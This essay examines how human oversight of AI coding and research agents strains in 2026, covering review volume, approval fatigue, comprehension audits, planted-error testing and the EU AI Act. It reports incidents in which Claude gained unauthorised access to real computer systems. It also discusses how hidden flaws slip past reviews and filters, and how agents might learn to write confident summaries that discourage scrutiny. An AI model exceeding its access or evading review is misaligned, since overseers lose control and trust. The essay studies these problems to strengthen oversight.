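Preparing for an outside check can reveal problems that an AI agent missed, as happened the same summer. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by having an AI agent search for the relevant records among its cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the agent missed a set of records, which staff discovered in August while preparing material for METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

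METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research and development. In November, METR examined the same question for the July models, with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

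*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was a smaller exercise based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training contributed much less to this judgment. The main reason will weaken as models become more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think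 its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

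## 2026: more output than people can review

Oversight can also fail on work that any competent engineer could check. If AI agents make 10,000 small changes to a company's software in a week and its engineers have time to read 500, the other 9,500 go in unread. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before experts can no longer understand it.

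### Oversight as a budget

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people in the field thought too much about actions nobody could understand. In the more ordinary situation he described, a person could understand any one of an agent's actions with enough time, but agents take so many that paying people to review each one that closely would be too expensive. A developer therefore has to decide how much human labour to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a flaw people can find.

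Suppose an agent fixes a bug and submits the change for review. In five minutes, a reviewer can read the change and see that the tests pass. In an hour, they can also study the surrounding code and the tests the agent added, and in a day they can go through a record of everything the agent did. A hidden vulnerability may get past the five-minute review but not the day-long one. Shlegeris accepts that some actions could be so subtle that checking one would use up a project's whole budget, which makes checking impossible in practice. But on this view, much of the danger comes from early powerful models that aren't much smarter than people. Such a model could easily hide something from one person with five minutes, but probably not from a project's entire staff.

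An oversight method is then worth having if it lets people judge equally well in less time. The debates about unread stories tested this kind of help. The same argument applies to the human ratings that developers buy. Contractors need 550 hours to make 33,000 judgements at a minute each, and the same money would pay for about 70 judgements that each take a full working day. Shlegeris thinks a few expensive judgements could be a better use of that money if large models learn from fewer examples.

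Reviews can also come too late. An agent that has to wait two days for approval sits idle in the meantime, and a rating is less useful if the model changes before the rating arrives. So a company may cut reviews short even if it has the money for careful ones.

### Three flaws out of a hundred

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 weekly changes contain a serious flaw. Engineers who read 500 of them at random see about five of the 100 flawed changes. If they recognise 60% of the flaws they see, they catch about three.

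More skilful engineers would hardly help, because even perfect readers would catch only five. It matters much more which changes they read. An AI filter could look at all 10,000 and pass the 500 most suspicious ones to people:

| How the 500 changes are chosen | Flaws among them | Flaws people catch | Flaws people miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 3 | 97 |
| By a good AI filter | 80 | 48 | 52 |
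| By a filter with the author model's blind spots | 10 | 6 | 94 |

Without a filter, engineers would have to read 8,000 changes to catch 48 flaws. But a filter loses most of its benefit if it runs on the model that wrote the code, because that model may fail to detect the kinds of mistakes it makes. Critics of automated research worry about the same kind of correlated error.

The engineers may not notice that they have the bad filter, because they now catch six flaws a week instead of three, which looks like progress. To tell which filter they have, they would need to read some of the 9,500 changes it didn't select, which contain 20 flaws with the good filter and 90 with the bad one. If they read an extra 500 of these at random every week, they would find about six flaws in ten weeks with the good filter and about 28 with the bad one. Getting a clear answer would therefore double their reading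 time for a couple of months, and the check would cover only flaws that people recognise when they see them.

### What the laboratories report

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but their number still matters for review because someone has to read them.

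The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the company's new constraint and calls it an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent a fifth of the day reviewing code and the rest writing it. If AI takes over all the writing, the engineer can review for five times as long. But with eight times as much code to read, each line gets at most five-eighths as much attention as before.

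To fill some of the gap, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they can merge. Anthropic tested it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs. But the test used code that Anthropic credits to its engineers, and Claude may do worse at finding mistakes in code that Claude wrote.

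By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do all of that without understanding the result. People are also increasingly using agents to supervise other agents. The share of agent sessions spent managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output rose from 10% to 22% in six months, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Neely (2026) in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*.

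OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's agents did about three days of work for every day of work by its researchers.

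Those researchers still stepped in often. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes. A second report under the same title, OpenAI's November *Research acceleration*, shows how quickly this is changing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates from it:

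| Time the task would take a person | Finished without human help, March (%) | Finished without human help, October (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 | 46 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 | 35 |

The agents' success rate depends heavily on the type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on code for running finished models. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's September charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This omission matters for oversight because people find the agents' work hardest to judge in those cases.

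Interventions are an ambiguous measure, because a drop could mean that agents are making fewer mistakes or that people are noticing fewer of them. Bodkin and colleagues add that an intervention doesn't show that the person understands the work, since someone can ask for another attempt just because the output looks wrong.

Some researchers say they now read little of the code that models write. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI wrote that researchers were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of work done by models, and that he hardly looked at raw code any more. A colleague who posts under the name roon wrote that people had to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another had written, though they had still read the code themselves a model generation or so earlier. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up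 to anymore." These accounts come from three people at two large companies, so they don't show how common the experience is. They are compatible with OpenAI's statement that people still make the important decisions, because a researcher can choose the next experiment from a summary without reading the code.

### How approving wears people down

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared on the rare occasions when they have to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise AI agents.

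Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users read the first few requests carefully, find them harmless, and gradually stop reading, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. To judge a request properly, a user has to remember the agent's plan and what it has already done, know the subject, and think about side effects, all while trying to finish their own work. Experienced developers take shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes the tests.

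A reviewer can reasonably stop reading requests. If one in a thousand is harmful and each takes a minute to judge, finding a harmful one takes almost 17 hours on average. But the records look the same whether or not the reviewer is paying attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster than their overseers can follow, and warns that this can continue unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails.

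Even people whose whole job is judging AI output sometimes let AI do it for them. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, recounts a 404 Media report that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts and grade the model's answers, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. The company presumably wanted human judgements because they are independent of the model's. If contractors hand the job to AI, developers may lose that independence without knowing it.

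The best evidence on loss of skill comes from Shen and Tamkin (2026), who ran randomised experiments with developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't significantly faster. Reviewers need to read and debug code, so companies that train junior staff this way may run short of competent reviewers in a few years. The experiments don't show that senior engineers lose skills built over decades. On that point, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on developers' own accounts, which are plausible but don't measure how much skill people lose or how fast.

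Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine gives people a page to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action while they try to keep track of a plan already under way. That makes oversight harder, but people could still learn to do it. Their stronger point is that the agents keep changing, so a user who has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again with its successor a few months later.

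They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies measure an agent's success partly by whether users approve its work, and they may train on those approvals. A tired user approves whatever is fluent and easy to skim, so training could teach the agent, without anyone intending it, to write confident summaries that discourage a closer look. Evaluators had the same problem in the 2024 experiment with RLHF, but here the raters would include every user who clicks "approve" without reading. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and don't show it operating in a real product.

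### Comprehension audits: an oral exam for the people responsible

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the researchers instead of the code. In a comprehension audit, the people responsible for a piece of AI-written work have to explain it, unaided, or the work stops. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. Independent auditors spend time inside the lab learning how it works, then follow its projects, code and experiments.
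2. They choose a "contribution", such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or shows signs that nobody read it.
3. They study it without telling the team, then call the team to a meeting at short notice, so that there is little time to cram.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.
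5. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. The team can appeal to a review board, which also looks for trends across audits.

The auditors want evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, so knowledge acquired the night before doesn't count. Every important aspect needs at least one person who can explain it, and the required depth varies:

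| Depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team reached its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the model and why it behaves as it does |

The lowest tier makes the exam possible, because nobody in the industry could pass a demanding exam on how a large model works inside. But that tier also allows a team to pass without knowing why its new training recipe changed the model's behaviour.

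If a team fails, the lab must pause any release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has learned what it was missing. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its right to release anything, and the lab must withdraw affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, because people who fear for their jobs would hide what they don't know.

The audits aim to detect a general loss of understanding, so a small sample goes a long way. If a fraction $f$ of all contributions would fail, the chance that $n$ random audits include at least one failure is

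$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Seventeen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 25%, but only a 58% chance if it is 5%. At the lower rate, reaching 99% would take 90 audits. Auditors would then depend more on warning signs, such as a large change that went through without any comments.

### Comments per thousand lines

Bodkin and colleagues examined code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations to see whether such warning signs are increasing. These projects had between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted changes per quarter. The study compared the first quarter of 2024, when the researchers could detect no AI-written changes, with the three quarters up to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of changes showed traces of AI, and the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code.

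The share of changes that somebody other than the author formally reviewed stayed at about 80% where the researchers detected no AI. It was typically eight points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the others. For accounts that submit hundreds of changes by automation, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the changes, down from about half in 2024.

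Reviewers seem to be putting in about as much effort as they did in 2024 and spreading it over far more code. There is nearly three times as much code, with 36 to 46% as many comments per line, so the total number of comments is roughly the same as before, perhaps slightly higher. This calculation is rough because it combines a median for regular contributors with an average over all changes. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has improved. Open-source volunteers also work differently from staff at a frontier lab, for which no comparable figures exist.

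### Understanding the code and still missing the bug

Someone can understand a piece of work and still not notice what is wrong with it. In the online shop, one engineer could explain how the code checks the stock and another how it takes the payment. The audit lets different people answer different questions, so this team might pass unless an auditor thought to ask what happens when two orders arrive at the same time. The physicians with the failing classifier likewise had skills they didn't use.

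Under the proposal's grading rules, errors of scientific judgement belong in the recommendations and aren't grounds for failure. In one fictional example, a team takes a shortcut under deadline pressure and still passes because its members understand the system, including the part they put off. An audit therefore shows that someone could recognise and repair a flaw if it came to light, but not that anyone has looked for one.

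That is still useful, because a team that doesn't understand its own work will probably find a subtle flaw only by luck. The threat of an exam may also make people read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to a machine. If this holds in AI labs, the audits could affect thousands of changes that no auditor sees. That might well be their main benefit, though Bodkin and colleagues treat it as secondary.

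Bodkin and colleagues budget about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (around 45 per audit) and 150 hours of the lab's time for a trial of at least 22 audits, which is modest for a company of this kind. Finding the auditors would be harder, because they need to be as expert as the people they examine and independent of the lab, which decides whether to let them in. No lab has tried the idea. If everyone passed a first trial, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the exam was too easy.

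### Fewer approvals, and more time for each

An engineer with 50 minutes a day for approvals can spend 15 seconds on each of 200 requests or ten minutes on each of five. Neely recommends fewer requests, a short list of actions that never get automatic approval, and a second check by a different system. Mitchell and colleagues likewise suggest letting an agent act alone within set limits and finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews the whole batch.

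The natural candidates for that short list are actions nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer database, sending money or publishing a model's weights. If an agent ruins a draft, someone can restore the old version. The drawback of this approach is that people see less of everything else, and some damage builds up through steps that each look reversible. Engineers can easily remove a bad line from a program, but if a flaw in the training data or code has already shaped a finished model, they may have to retrain it, assuming they find the flaw at all. So somebody has to decide in advance what counts as irreversible, and that decision will affect the outcome more than any single approval does.

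### Samples and planted errors

Random reading caught only three flaws in a hundred in the earlier example, so it is a poor way to catch flaws, but it is a much better way to estimate how common they are. If engineers know they recognise 60% of flaws and they find three in 500 changes, they can estimate that about 1% of all changes are flawed, or 100 a week. One week's estimate is rough, but a jump from three flaws found to twelve would be hard to miss, and management could stop the agents until someone found the cause.

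Finding a flaw is also more useful if the agents repeat the same mistakes. Finding three unrelated flaws lets people correct only those three, but if all 100 flaws come from one bad habit of the model, people can use the three they find to search for similar ones in the other 9,500 changes. The weakness that makes the filter unreliable can thus make a sample more valuable, provided that the people reading it recognise the habit as a mistake.

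The engineers can learn their own detection rate only by testing themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches, as researchers did in the critique experiments. A reviewer who starts to miss them may need a break or a different job for a while. Companies could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the work gets more complicated. But managers can easily use such data to judge staff, and reviewers who know their reviews are timed may linger over each page to look diligent. Planting realistic errors also takes expert time, and someone has to make sure the errors never reach the finished product.

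### Slowing down to the speed of understanding

A lab could also have its agents produce only as much as people can read. In the example, the engineers would need 20 weeks to read one week's 10,000 changes, so the company would have to work at a twentieth of its current speed. The engineers would still miss 40 of the 100 flaws, because they recognise only 60% of the flaws they see. No company is likely to accept that slowdown for all of its code, though it might for the small part that controls training or security.

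Other proposals would slow down the development of new models. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common limits on how strong their models may become, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. One way to set such a limit is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. He considers the measure excellent for research but sees several drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, so a lab could stay within the limit and still make its models considerably more capable.

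The milestone may be harder to define than the limit. Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the existing proposals for pausing or pacing requires proof that the people in charge understand what they are building. Comprehension audits could supply part of that proof. A lab would move on to a stronger model only if its staff could explain how they had built the current one. That would be a clear rule, but the objection about detection applies to it too. Also, most of what people need to know before training a stronger model is in the tier where the exam is least demanding.

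A lab that slows down alone also bears most of the losses from doing so. Anthropic argues that if one lab paused, another would take the lead, and has called for a mechanism that would let labs in several countries slow down together and verify that the others were doing so. Meanwhile, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. If the central estimate is right, halving Anthropic's current speed would only return the company to its earlier one.

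### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and interpret the output. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's decisions. Most companies will have to comply by December 2027, according to McClune.

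Article 14 lists many of the abilities an overseer needs, including some that people lacked in the experiments. But it doesn't specify how well an overseer has to understand the system, and McClune complains that nobody has explained how companies should meet the requirement or how anyone will enforce it. A recruiter may have full authority to overrule a ranking but only 15 seconds to look at each one, and still have nearly everything Article 14 requires on paper. The article also doesn't normally apply to the coding agents that AI labs use in their own research, because writing software isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses.
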